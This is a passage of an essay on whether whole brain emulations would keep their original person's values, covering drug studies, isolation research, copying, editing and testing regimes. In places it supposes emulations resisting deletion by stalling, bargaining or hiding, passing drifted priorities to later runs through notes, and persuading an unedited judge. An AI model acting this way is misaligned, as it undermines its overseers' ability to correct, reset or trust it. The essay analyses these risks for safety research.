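These were answers to imaginary dilemmas, and *Normal Human Variation*, an article on whether drugs could improve people morally, warned against reading too much into them. A later experiment used real pain and real money. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked volunteers to make 172 choices between earning more money and preventing electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. The computer then carried out one of the choices. Leaving out a correction for loss aversion, their model of each choice was

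$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s,$$

where $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is how much the person minds the harm. Someone is indifferent when the money offered for each shock equals $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, so a change in $\kappa$ changes their price.

In a trial with 89 volunteers, one dose of citalopram raised the average price of shocking a stranger from 44p to 73p, and the price of shocking oneself from 35p to 60p. In a separate trial with 86 volunteers, levodopa, which raises dopamine, had a weaker and less welcome effect. People on the placebo demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, while people on levodopa showed no significant difference and gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the task. Neither drug changed how much pain people could bear. The volunteers still understood what a shock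 was, but weighed it differently. In the previous section's formula, the drugs seem to have changed $V$ but not $c$.

Long-term treatment with dopamine drugs can have much larger effects. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain. Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and eating. In conference results reported by MDedge, 17% of the patients on agonists had at least one of these disorders, compared with 7% of the others. Gambling problems affected 3.5% of those on agonists and 1.6% of the others, and compulsive buying affected 7.2% and 2.9%. A manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, but that support would give little reason to exaggerate the harm.

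A survey at one moment can't prove that the drugs caused the disorders, because doctors choose who receives them. Later research followed patients over time, and the American Academy of Neurology reported a five-year incidence of 52% among people who had ever taken an agonist and 12% among those who never had. In the same group of patients, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) found in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* that disorders remained common after doctors cut the dose, even by more than half, but that the excess was no longer statistically significant in people who stopped the drug. This makes a causal effect much more likely. The disorders can also take years to appear. In a smaller group of 46 patients on agonists, 18 developed a disorder, between 3 and 114 months after starting treatment.

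### Why people usually stay themselves

Defenders of emulation can fairly reply that people keep their characters through a great deal of physical change, such as ageing, small strokes and decades of antidepressants. The study by Koenigs and colleagues supports this, because the 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain made much the same moral judgements as the healthy group. Most Parkinson's patients on agonists in the 2010 study had none of the four disorders. A chemical change isn't always for the worse, either, since citalopram made people less willing to hurt others.

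The medical cases also can't show how likely an emulation is to have faults like these. Doctors study patients with striking symptoms, whereas an emulation's errors might fall mostly where they make little difference. A drug acts on a living brain that can adapt to it, and Parkinson's disease has already damaged the dopamine system in the patients who take agonists. People's answers about imaginary emergencies also don't reveal what they would do in real ones. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with ventromedial damage looked coldly utilitarian in the dilemmas, but in a bargaining game they rejected unfair offers more often than other people, even though refusing cost them real money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. A single fault in an emulation could likewise make it too detached in one situation and too hot-tempered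 in another.

The reply is strongest for errors scattered across the scan, which resemble ordinary wear and tear. It is weaker for errors in the update rules, because people who age normally still have working human rules for learning and repair. A wrong rule that acts everywhere is more like a permanent dose of an untested drug. Many such errors would probably be harmless, but developers would need to know which ones before giving an emulation much power.

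### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Neuroscientists may never be able to record every cell in a living human brain. One remedy is to have a computer tune the model's unknown parameters until it behaves correctly. Researchers have already modelled parts of the fruit fly's brain this way, tuning some parameters so that the model reproduces the fly's behaviour or performs a task.

Some critics of emulation research argue that every gap filled like this weakens the safety case, because it is easier to train a part that works than one that works as the human's did. Training searches for any parameter settings that make the error small on the available data. The real brain's settings should meet that test, but a huge number of others may too. If the data cover only a few hours, an emulation that uses different settings can pass and still behave differently from the person over a year.

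For example, engineers might not know how a feeling of guilt changes what a person does next time. They could train a replacement learning rule until the emulation picked up new skills as quickly as the original person had. A rule that strengthened whatever behaviour had just succeeded might pass that test easily. But if the original got her way by humiliating a colleague, she would feel ashamed and stop, whereas the emulation would learn that humiliating people works. The emulation might seem exactly like her for the first half-minute of any conversation, but become less like her with every month of experience.

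It would also be easier to measure whether an emulation does useful work than whether it is humane, so engineers would probably train it for usefulness. As argued in the previous section, an emulation is more trustworthy than an imitator because it runs on the person's own internal dynamics. Any part that engineers train to give the right outputs loses this advantage, and a model built only from a person's behaviour doesn't have it.

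Machine learning is riskier for some tasks than others, though. Software that traces nerve fibres through microscope images doesn't add new motives, and people can check its work against the images. Fitting one unknown number in a well-understood equation is close to ordinary measurement. The risk is greatest when a flexible network replaces a whole learning mechanism and its makers judge it only by the emulation's overall performance. They could reduce this risk by training each part on measurements from real neurons, then testing its predictions for conditions not covered by its training data, such as a new drug or a sleepless night. But neuroscientists lack such measurements for slow changes.

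### Testing whether the person's values survived

The most direct test would be to let the original person and the emulation live for a year and then compare their values. This isn't possible with current scanning methods, which destroy the brain. Even with a harmless scan, the comparison wouldn't be easy, because a year of different experiences would change the two differently.

The next best option is to test the original repeatedly before the scan. A volunteer could take the test with shocks and money every month for two years. If her price for hurting a stranger always fell between 40p and 50p, an emulation that asked for 10p would be outside her normal range. The tests would have to include hard choices with real stakes, because the patients with frontal damage did well on easy moral questions. They should also include the opinions of people who know her. A clinical psychologist rated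 those patients' capacity for empathy and guilt from interviews and reports by their families, and found severe impairment in most of them.

Passing a test on the first day would show that the scan had captured the volunteer's values, but it would reveal almost nothing about the update rules. To test those, developers would have to watch the emulation for about as long as they meant to rely on it. Some of the Parkinson's patients took years to develop a problem, so a month of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how an emulation would behave over a decade of work. Running the emulation faster would shorten the test, if speed didn't affect the result.

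Researchers would struggle to judge the method as a whole from a small number of emulations. If 20 emulations of 20 different people all seemed unchanged after a year, the true rate of serious change could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the Parkinson's study (17% versus 7%), researchers would need about 160 emulations and a similar number of ordinary people for comparison. The 160 couldn't all be copies of one person, because those copies would share the same scan and vulnerabilities. Developers could practise on mice and monkeys first and find many technical faults, but those tests wouldn't show whether an emulated person still kept promises.

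Some tests don't require the original. Engineers could start the same emulation many times from the same saved state, vary each uncertain update rule within its plausible range, and check whether the emulation's choices differed after a simulated year. If they didn't, the exact rule would matter less. Engineers could also simulate a dose of citalopram and check whether emulations became more reluctant to hurt others, as the volunteers did on average. But these tests can't reveal the effect of a mechanism that nobody knew to include, and each long run might put someone through a year of life with a damaged mind.

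Developers who couldn't validate the update rules might instead restart the emulation from its original scan every week. In the toy model, this would keep the drift below 0.08 units in all three cases. But each restart would erase everything the emulation had learned since the last one, so it could do only work that it could finish within a week or continue from written notes. The developers would also have to trust those notes, since an emulation that had begun to drift could use them to pass its new priorities on to its next run.

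## What running faster, being copied and losing a body would do to a person

Even if the scan is perfect, the update rules are right, and the emulation starts with exactly the character of its original, it could still come to behave differently. Healthy people also change when their circumstances do, and nobody has ever lived in an emulation's circumstances. It might run far faster than everyone it used to know, share its past with other copies, and have no body except a simulated one.

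### Living faster than everyone else

An emulation's *speedup* is the time it experiences divided by the time that passes on the clock. At a speedup of $s$, a wait of length $t$ feels as long as $s \times t$.

| On the clock | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human takes a minute to reply | 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | about 17 hours |
| A human colleague sleeps for eight hours | 40 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
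| A year passes | 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

Supporters of the strategy often have in mind speeds that today's hardware is far too slow to reach. At 5 times human speed, an emulation could keep up its friendships by message. At 1,000 times, if its daughter took a minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait about 17 hours for the reply, and it would live a thousand years for every year of her life. Other fast emulations could keep it company, but only if they ran nearby. A signal takes about a fifth of a second to travel through optical fibre to the far side of the world and back, which would feel like more than three minutes at that speed.

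AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* lists this difficulty in dealing with normal-speed humans as a concern. One reason to worry is that supervision would be harder, since a manager who read a report every Monday would find nineteen years of work in each one. The emulation would also lose the informal correction most people get from friends and relatives who notice them becoming strange.

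Salamon treats speed as an advantage. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb, and that with emulations running 1,000 times faster than people, a lead like that would give the leading side 4,000 years to design careful safety measures. But the emulations would have to live through those 4,000 years and still care about people for whom only four years had passed. Strange circumstances could make a healthy brain drift just as a wrong update rule would, and at this speed an emulation would reach day 1,000 of the previous section's toy model in one calendar day.

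### How much people change over a lifetime

Psychologists have followed some people for fifty or sixty years. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared personality tests that 1,795 Americans took as adolescents with tests they took 50 years later. It measured how well people kept their rank on each trait, such as whether the most sociable teenagers became the most sociable pensioners. The average correlation was 0.31 after correction for measurement error, where 1 would mean that nobody's rank had changed and 0 that the early ranking predicted nothing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more sociable of two classmates has about a 60% chance of still being the more sociable one 50 years later, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

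Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found even less stability. Teachers had rated Scottish children on six characteristics, and 63 years later 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. In a simple comparison, none of the six early ratings significantly predicted the later ones. Damian and colleagues suspect this was partly because different people did the rating at each age. When Harris and colleagues allowed for that, they found that stability of moods, one of the six characteristics, did persist.

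These studies began with teenagers, who are still maturing, whereas developers would probably scan adults. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier study of 99 men who took the same test in middle age and 30 years later. The correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74, depending on the scale, so character seems to be more stable in adults, though far from fixed.

For a fast emulation, the most important question is whether personality changes keep adding up. Earlier research had found that traits shift by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation in some decades of life. If that continued, traits such as conscientiousness would shift by about a full standard deviation between the ages of 20 and 70. Damian and colleagues found an average shift of half a standard deviation over their 50-year study, which suggests that changes accumulate but that something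 slows them down. Nobody knows whether that slowing would continue for centuries, and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through the full length of the longest of these studies in 23 days.

Most of the change was for the better. People generally become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally steady as they age, and also more assertive and dominant. Some of this may come from experiences such as starting a job or a first relationship, which a busy emulation might never repeat. Personality traits also differ from values, since someone can work conscientiously for a bad cause.

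### What isolation did to volunteers

The Mars-500 experiment is closer to an emulation's situation. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) studied six healthy men who spent 520 days in a sealed habitat in Moscow, simulating a flight to Mars and back. For most of that time, their messages to mission control took as long as they would on a real flight. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed would live through the mission in twelve and a half hours.

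The men reacted very differently. Two showed no disturbance. One reported symptoms of depression, usually very mild, in 93% of the weeks. Another slept badly for so long that his alertness often suffered. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other, which is a bad sign for emulations that have to take instructions from slow outsiders. However, two of the men accounted for 85% of all conflicts. According to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, a shorter simulation of 105 days had no measurable effect on stress or sleep, so the length of confinement may matter.

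Psychologists also asked the Mars-500 crew about their values every month. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) reports that the men came to put less weight on benevolence (the well-being of others), tradition and stimulation, and more on directing their own lives. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports that benevolence also declined in the crew of the 105-day simulation and in 12 cosmonauts on the International Space Station. People relying on an emulation would fear the same changes in it.

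But the changes may not last. *Personal values among crew members during long-duration space missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2024) studied 12 people who spent four to six months on the station. Benevolence fell and the importance of power rose during the missions, but the crew's values afterward were much the same as before. Benevolence doesn't always fall in isolation, either. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues, 2019) followed four Chinese volunteers through 180 days of confinement. Their benevolence rose and power became less important to them, but their universalism, or concern for people in general and for nature, declined. An isolated group may therefore become kinder to its own members while caring less about everyone else.

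With four to twelve people in each study, any of these results could be due to chance. The volunteers also knew when they would get out, and the Mars-500 crew could quit at any time. The station crews returned to their old values, which suggests that isolation shifts people's priorities without changing their character. However, those crews went back to ordinary life, and a fast emulation might not.

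### Being one of several copies

Psychologists have no data on people who have been copied, so we can only reason about what copying would do to them. Two copies start in the same state and follow the same rules, but they receive different inputs, so their states soon differ. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed could each live through about nineteen years of separate experience in a week.

Suppose a surgeon called Ruth agrees to a scan that destroys her brain, and developers start two copies. Both remember marrying Daniel, buying the flat and promising him they would be home on Sunday. Each is sincere when she says the flat is hers. Ruth could sign a contract before the scan to settle who owns the flat, but a contract can't settle which copy is married to Daniel or is the mother of his children. She may have been generous all her life without ever facing a rival whose claim was equal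 to her own.

Whether copies of a person would be loyal to each other depends on what they want, even though they have the same values. If Ruth wants fewer children to die of malaria, her copies can work together towards that, but if she wants to live in her flat, they will all want the same flat and be in conflict over it. Copies of a selfish person would therefore not necessarily be united, though each could predict the others well while they were still alike.

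Copies who did get on might agree too easily. Sandal, in *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, reports that the Mars-500 crew came to see most of their values as more alike over time and were very reluctant to express negative feelings towards each other, increasingly so near the end. Those men came from different countries, whereas copies of one person would start with the same opinions and blind spots. A copy that was going wrong might therefore find that all its closest colleagues agreed with it.

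A copy might also know that its employer would delete it at the end of a task. If it had existed for only ten minutes, it might regard this as no worse than forgetting a dull meeting, especially if another copy was carrying on with its life. But a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through six weeks during a one-hour task and eleven months during an eight-hour shift. By then it would have memories, friendships and plans that no other copy shared. It would have a strong reason to stall, bargain or hide and, with no future, little use for a good reputation. Some people behave honourably when they know they are about to die, so this wouldn't make every copy treacherous. But Ruth's forty honest years as a surgeon would be weak evidence of how her copy would behave when it was about to be deleted.

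Employers could save copies instead of deleting them. Salamon suggests that an emulation could save itself when it was most productive and return to that state whenever it began to feel different. She adds that "Big Brother" could do the same to keep a person's goals from changing. Whoever held the files would have enormous power over the emulation. Each reset would also erase its memories of years of friendship with colleagues, who would still remember them.

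### A brain without its body

Even a perfect copy of a brain is not a copy of the whole person. The heart, gut, skin and glands constantly send signals to the brain, but an emulation receives only the signals its makers provide.

The best evidence about losing the use of a body comes from *locked-in syndrome*, in which damage to the brainstem leaves people conscious but paralysed and unable to speak. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked patients to rate their present lives on a scale from +5, for the best period before the illness, to −5, for the worst period ever. Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or above, and their median rating was +3. The median for the other 18 was −4.

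Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues followed patients with locked-in syndrome for six years (*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, 2015). Nearly 75% of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and how disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama note that carers and relatives tend to expect patients' quality of life to be worse (*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, 2023).

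These results are probably too optimistic. Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a patients' association, and 77 never replied. Another 26 left out answers needed for the analysis, and they were in more pain than the rest. The patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have made some of them less frank. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Most patients had also recovered some movement in their limbs. Still, it is hard to claim after this survey that losing the use of one's body must drive a person mad.

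Locked-in syndrome is much weaker evidence about losing the body's signals, because patients still have hearts that race and glands that release hormones, and many can still feel touch. Hormones affect motivation. For example, men whose doctors suppress their testosterone to treat prostate cancer usually lose much of their sex drive. The patients with frontal damage lacked an emotional reaction to hurting someone. If a lurch in the stomach is part of that reaction, an emulation without a stomach might find cruelty a little easier. The effect may be small, since people paralysed from the neck down lose much of this feedback without becoming callous. Detailed simulated organs could supply the missing signals, but a programmer would have to decide how strong they should be.

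### Whether values hold in unfamiliar conditions

Speed, copying and a simulated body might each be bearable, but some AI safety researchers worry more generally that even a happy emulation's moral judgment could become unreliable. Evolution and learning shaped people's moral reactions in a narrow range of conditions. Like a machine-learning system's answers, those reactions may be dependable only within that range. Outside it, a good person's values might give nearly arbitrary answers.

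For example, suppose one of Ruth's copies manages a data centre and has to free some memory. May she shut down someone else's emulation if she saves the file first? What if nobody plans to run the file again, or if an identical copy is running on the next machine? Her conscience evolved to deal with killing, sleep and forgetting, and shutting down an emulation is not quite any of these. In the terms used earlier, Ruth's $c$ has no settled way to describe these outcomes, so her $V$ has no reliable input, and a faithful copy of her brain would have the same gap.

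Someone could make this worse by searching for a wrong argument that Ruth would find irresistible. She might also find one herself after a century of thinking with few people to contradict her.

People have some protection against their values going wrong, because they can check their instincts and their reasoning against each other. If a grand theory implies that a whole class of people should die, a decent person feels sick and doubts the theory. But cults and totalitarian movements have recruited many apparently ordinary people, so both checks can fail together. Unfamiliar conditions don't always corrupt people's values, however. Office workers in large cities live very differently from the hunter-gatherers whose brains they inherited, and their values are not random. But that change took hundreds of generations and everyone went through it together, whereas an emulation could leave familiar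 conditions in an afternoon.

### Whether people would adapt

Hanson is more optimistic in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, arguing that people adapt to strange conditions and that employers would choose to copy those who cope well. The evidence above partly supports this. Two of the six men in Mars-500 had no trouble during 17 months of confinement, and most locked-in patients who answered the survey were not unhappy. Copying would make selection easier than it is for astronauts, since employers could try out many emulations and copy only the ones that stayed well.

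But a person may cope by changing their values. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy ones could not let go of their old values. This flexibility helps patients, but it could be dangerous in an emulation that people rely on to keep caring about biological humans. The emulation that adapted best to living a thousand times faster than its family might be the one that had stopped missing them. Developers who selected for contentment and productivity could select for such emulations without noticing.

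They could instead make the conditions less strange. An emulation could live in a simulated town with weather and meals, among friends running at the same speed, and have a body that could feel tiredness and touch. Simulating these things would take extra computing power, but probably not much compared with simulating the brain. Running at normal speed would remove most of the isolation, but also most of the advantage over a biological worker.

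A compromise would be to alternate, with fast periods for work and slow ones for ordinary life. Sandal and Smith's results give some reason to hope that this would work, since the station crews seem to have regained their old priorities by the time they were home. Suppose an emulation works for $W$ days of its own time at speedup $s$, then spends $R$ days at human speed with its family. For each day on the clock, it does

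$$\frac{W}{W/s + R}$$

days of work. With 180 days of work, 30 days at home and a speedup of 1,000, that comes to about six. Faster hardware would hardly help, because the work already takes only about four hours on the clock and the rest of the month goes on the visit home. The emulation could take its holidays at full speed in the simulated town, which would cost almost no time, but it would then be going home to other emulations.

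## Editing and enhancing emulated minds

The changes discussed so far happen by accident or because of how the emulation lives. People could also change an emulation on purpose, and software makes this tempting. A surgeon gets only one attempt at operating on a living brain, but a programmer can save an emulation, try a change on a copy, measure the result, and discard the copy if it is worse. If the change is an improvement, the programmer can install it in every other copy almost at once.

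The case for trusting an emulation depends on its likeness to a decent person, and each edit could make it less like that person.

### Kinds of edit, from mild to drastic

The mildest edit would imitate a drug. A programmer could change how strongly simulated receptors respond to serotonin in a single brain region, which no pill can do. Even this kind of edit could alter how someone weighs harm, since citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made volunteers demand more money to hurt a stranger.

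Programmers could also adjust the model's parameters in ways that no drug allows. They might let synapses strengthen twice as readily so that the emulation could learn a language in weeks. But the change would apply to every experience, so the emulation might also learn twice as fast from painful ones, such as insults.

Adding neurons would go further. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans and across species, and suggests that extra computing power could act like a larger working memory. He also discusses a proposed "codic cortex", a new brain region that would perceive the structure of computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. There is some evidence that brains can use new parts. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe mice born with a gene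 for an extra light-sensitive pigment, which developed colour vision like a primate's. An adult would probably adapt more slowly. Sotala and Valpola expect a living brain to need months or years to integrate an artificial extension, and nobody could predict how the person would think afterwards.

Some edits would remove traits instead. Sotala points out that a mind that never became bored or tired would have a clear advantage over humans. But boredom makes people stop and ask whether a task is worth doing. He also warns of *wireheading*, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. For example, an emulation distressed by its friends' deaths might make itself believe they were still alive. It might then see no reason to undo the edit.

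Merging would combine two people's minds by connecting their brains. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least millions of connections. For comparison, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the halves of a human brain contains 200 to 250 million fibres. Connecting two living brains this way would be a huge surgical problem. But if one computer ran emulations of Albert and Bob, linking a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's might be no different from linking two of Albert's own. A light merger would let them exchange information occasionally, while a full one might leave a single stream of thought. An economist merged with a physicist could notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to look for.

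Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that nobody knows how to merge minds so that the result stays sane. Even if Albert and Bob shared their main values, merging them could produce new preferences that neither had foreseen. An enemy could also build a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. The main difficulty for anyone relying on the merged mind is that it would be a different person from Albert or Bob, so their honest lives are only weak evidence about it.

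The most drastic edit would replace parts of the brain with trained networks. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that people will probably have to give up their biological core to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, either by replacing it gradually or by uploading and then enhancing the upload. Developers would also have a practical reason to replace parts, since a trained network might do the same job with much less computing power. But if they replaced enough parts, they would have a new AI with someone's memories, and the original person's good character would be little reason to trust it.

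### Improving a brain without understanding it

Researchers might be able to copy a brain long before they knew how to improve one. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how they could still improve emulations by trial and error. They would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation and give each a different education, or a different alteration imitating a drug, an operation or a genetic change. They would test all the copies, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free the hardware. Shulman expects most brain alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being able to delete failed copies.

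Today's hardware could not support this on a large scale. If one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, as estimated earlier, a thousand running at once would need 10 to 40 million. Each edit would also need a long test, because a week would be too short to reveal an effect that appears as slowly as the Parkinson's patients' compulsive behaviour.

The loop would also favour volunteers who could accept that hundreds of people who remembered being them would wake up confused or psychotic and then be deleted. Someone who could accept this calmly might not be the best template for powerful minds.

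### What happens to traits nobody measures

Suppose a hospital employs an emulation of Ruth, the surgeon from the previous section, to review medical scans. The hospital makes 1,000 edited copies and keeps the one that gives the most correct diagnoses per hour. Ruth has always taken time to write a few kind words to frightened patients. A copy that cares slightly less about these patients will finish more scans, so it is more likely to be kept, even though nobody intended to make Ruth less kind.

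To put numbers on this, suppose that productivity and kindness both follow bell curves among the edited copies, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The best of 1,000 copies will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in productivity. Its expected kindness, compared with the average copy and also in standard deviations, is

$$3.2 \times \rho.$$

With a weak negative correlation of −0.2, the winner would be about 0.65 standard deviations less kind than the average copy. Ten similar rounds would reduce kindness by about 6.5 standard deviations in total.

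Kindness could decline even if it were unrelated to productivity. Most random changes to a working brain damage something. The hospital would discard edits that made Ruth worse at reading scans, but would have no reason to discard ones that damaged only her kindness.

The hospital could also test for kindness, which would help, but a search through many copies would still turn up some that pass by mistake. If 900 of the 1,000 copies had become less kind and the test wrongly passed 1% of them, nine would get through, and one of those might well be the most productive copy.

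### How small risks add up

Now suppose that the developers are careful, and each edit has a 99% chance of preserving the values that matter. If failures are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that those values survive 100 edits is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The chance of surviving every edit falls below one half at the 69th. For a 95% chance of surviving all 100, an edit could fail only about once in 1,950 times. To be 95% confident that a method was this reliable, developers would need to see about 5,800 edits in a row without a failure.

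The 99% figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If tests caught nine out of ten bad edits and developers undid those, the chance of surviving 100 edits would rise to about 90%. Failures also might not be independent. If the whole 1% came from doubt about whether a technique worked at all, 100 edits would be no riskier than one. But an emulation whose values had already shifted might choose its next edit less carefully, so a small failure could lead to a larger one.

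One precaution is to let each version approve the next. Ruth would agree to an edit only after meeting a copy that had undergone it and deciding that the copy still cared about the right things. This limits the size of each change but not the total change. If every version accepts a successor whose values differ from its own by at most $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ edits they can differ from the original values by as much as $n\varepsilon$. Suppose Ruth's concern for strangers is 80 on a scale of 100, and no version will accept a change of more than one point. After 60 approved edits it could be 20, because each version compares its successor with itself rather than with the original Ruth.

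If the changes were random, most would cancel out, and 60 one-point steps would typically move the score by about 8 points. The danger is greatest when something pushes every step the same way, as selection for productivity might.

Shulman cites a distinction by the philosopher Derek Parfit that explains what has gone wrong. Two stages of a person are psychologically *connected* if there are direct links between them, such as a memory or an intention, and *continuous* if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. Parfit was writing about survival, and continuity may be enough for Ruth to feel that she has survived. But people who trusted the emulation because they trusted Ruth need her values to persist, and a chain of approvals doesn't guarantee that.

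A version may approve a change in values because of the values it already has. In Shulman's example, someone who cares only about her own future selves is about to become two copies. Because she cares equally about both, she would have a selfish reason to make each care about the other as much as about itself, which would leave them less selfish than she is. This change is pleasant, but the same reasoning could lead to less pleasant ones.

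### Evidence from deep brain stimulation

*Deep brain stimulation* is probably the closest thing in medicine to making adjustable edits to a working brain. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device like a pacemaker sends pulses through them. Doctors mostly use it to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and they can adjust the pulses or switch them off.

Some patients' personalities seem to change after deep brain stimulation. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients who developed hypersexuality and others who became more apathetic. Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies provided significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or the sense of self, and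 they criticized ethicists for relying too heavily on this link. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that such changes still matter morally, but agreed that they seem relatively rare.

*Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and also found little evidence that personality traits change. However, most of the studies were too small to detect any but the strongest effects, and only one was a randomised trial. The studies also measured mainly broad traits such as extraversion, and very few looked at people's goals and values, which matter more here.

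Newer studies haven't settled the question. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients who had stimulation with 23 who took only drugs. Of five personality traits, only extraversion differed, and it was lower in the stimulated group. But that group had been ill for about twice as long, and nobody had tested either group before treatment.

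Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 stimulated patients and their close relatives to look back and say how the patient had changed. Twelve patients thought they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more emotionally unstable. The disease itself could explain these results, because it gets worse over the years and the study had no untreated patients for comparison.

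The result most relevant to editing is that patients and relatives disagreed. Eight of the patients thought they had become more agreeable, while relatives tended to see less kindness and more suspicion, and nobody can say who was right. An edited emulation might similarly report, sincerely, that it had become a better person while everyone who knew it disagreed. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues point out that patients also usually decide whether to continue treatment while the current is on, so any change in their personality could influence the decision.

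This evidence is mildly encouraging about small edits, since most patients don't seem to become different people. It is less useful for enhancement, because doctors treating Parkinson's target circuits for movement and try to leave the rest of the mind alone, whereas making an emulation more intelligent would mean changing thought itself. Doctors have also begun to use stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, where the purpose is to change the patient's thoughts and behaviour.

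### Whether an emulation could become superintelligent and stay humane

In the hopeful view, a careful emulation would start with small improvements and wait a long time between them. Each version would use its greater intelligence to study its own brain, so it would understand the next edit better than its predecessor understood the last. If the chance that an edit fails to preserve the emulation's values starts at 1% and halves after every ten edits, the chance that those values survive levels off at about 82%, no matter how many edits follow. The emulation might also stop once it was clever enough to help design other AI safely.

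Sceptics expect each edit to become riskier as the brain becomes less human. If the chance of failure started at 1% per edit and doubled after every ten edits, the emulation's values would have less than a 4% chance of surviving 50 edits. A small chemical change can already alter someone's personality, and making a person far more intelligent would be a much larger intervention. Salamon, who favours investigating emulation as a route to safe AI, warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast."

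The sceptics also argue that a designed system would be easier to improve safely. Sotala notes that engineers could build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. No such documents exist for a brain. Language models lack them too, but if a model turns out badly, its developers can change the training and start again. Nobody could do the same with Ruth, because her character comes from her childhood.

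The hopeful view requires the emulation to learn how to preserve its values before it has lost too many of them. This is possible, and most plausible if the edits are few and modest. Even an emulation that failed might keep some concern for people. But each further edit makes Ruth's good character weaker evidence about what the emulation will do. After enough edits, its makers would face the usual problem of judging the motives of an unfamiliar and very powerful mind.

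### Reversible edits, unedited judges and limits

Developers could start with edits that are easy to undo. According to Wilt and colleagues, doctors can often deal quickly with emotional side effects of brain stimulation by changing the settings. Switching off an edit to an emulation, however, would not remove the habits and beliefs the emulation acquired while the edit was on. Restoring a saved state would remove them, along with everything else the emulation had learned since, and the emulation might object. Pugh and colleagues describe the same conflict in patients, who may want one thing under stimulation and another without it. Before making an edit, developers should therefore agree with the unedited person on whose wishes will count.

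They could also keep an unedited copy of Ruth as a judge. Before each edit, they would start her afresh from the original file, so that her own standards didn't drift, and ask her to compare the proposed version with herself rather than with the previous version. If she refused any version whose concern for strangers was more than five points below her own, 60 edits could not lower that concern from 80 to 20. She would also know things about herself that no psychologist could, such as what she would never do for money.

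But she would share the original Ruth's blind spots, and she might reject real moral progress, much as people at twenty often would have disapproved of some opinions they held at sixty. She would also struggle to judge a mind much more intelligent than hers. An edited version that wanted her approval would have an unusual advantage, because it would remember being her and know which arguments she finds hard to resist. Showing her how that version behaved in staged situations, when it didn't know she was watching, would be safer than letting the two talk. Judges copied from several people would be harder to fool in the same way.

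Finally, developers could limit the edits they make. Limiting the total change from the original would be more useful than limiting the change at each step, for the reason given above. They might also forbid any change to motivation or the social emotions. Sotala mentions formal proof as another way to ensure that an edit doesn't change a mind's goals, but someone would first have to write down the emulation's goals, and copying a person was appealing because it made this unnecessary.

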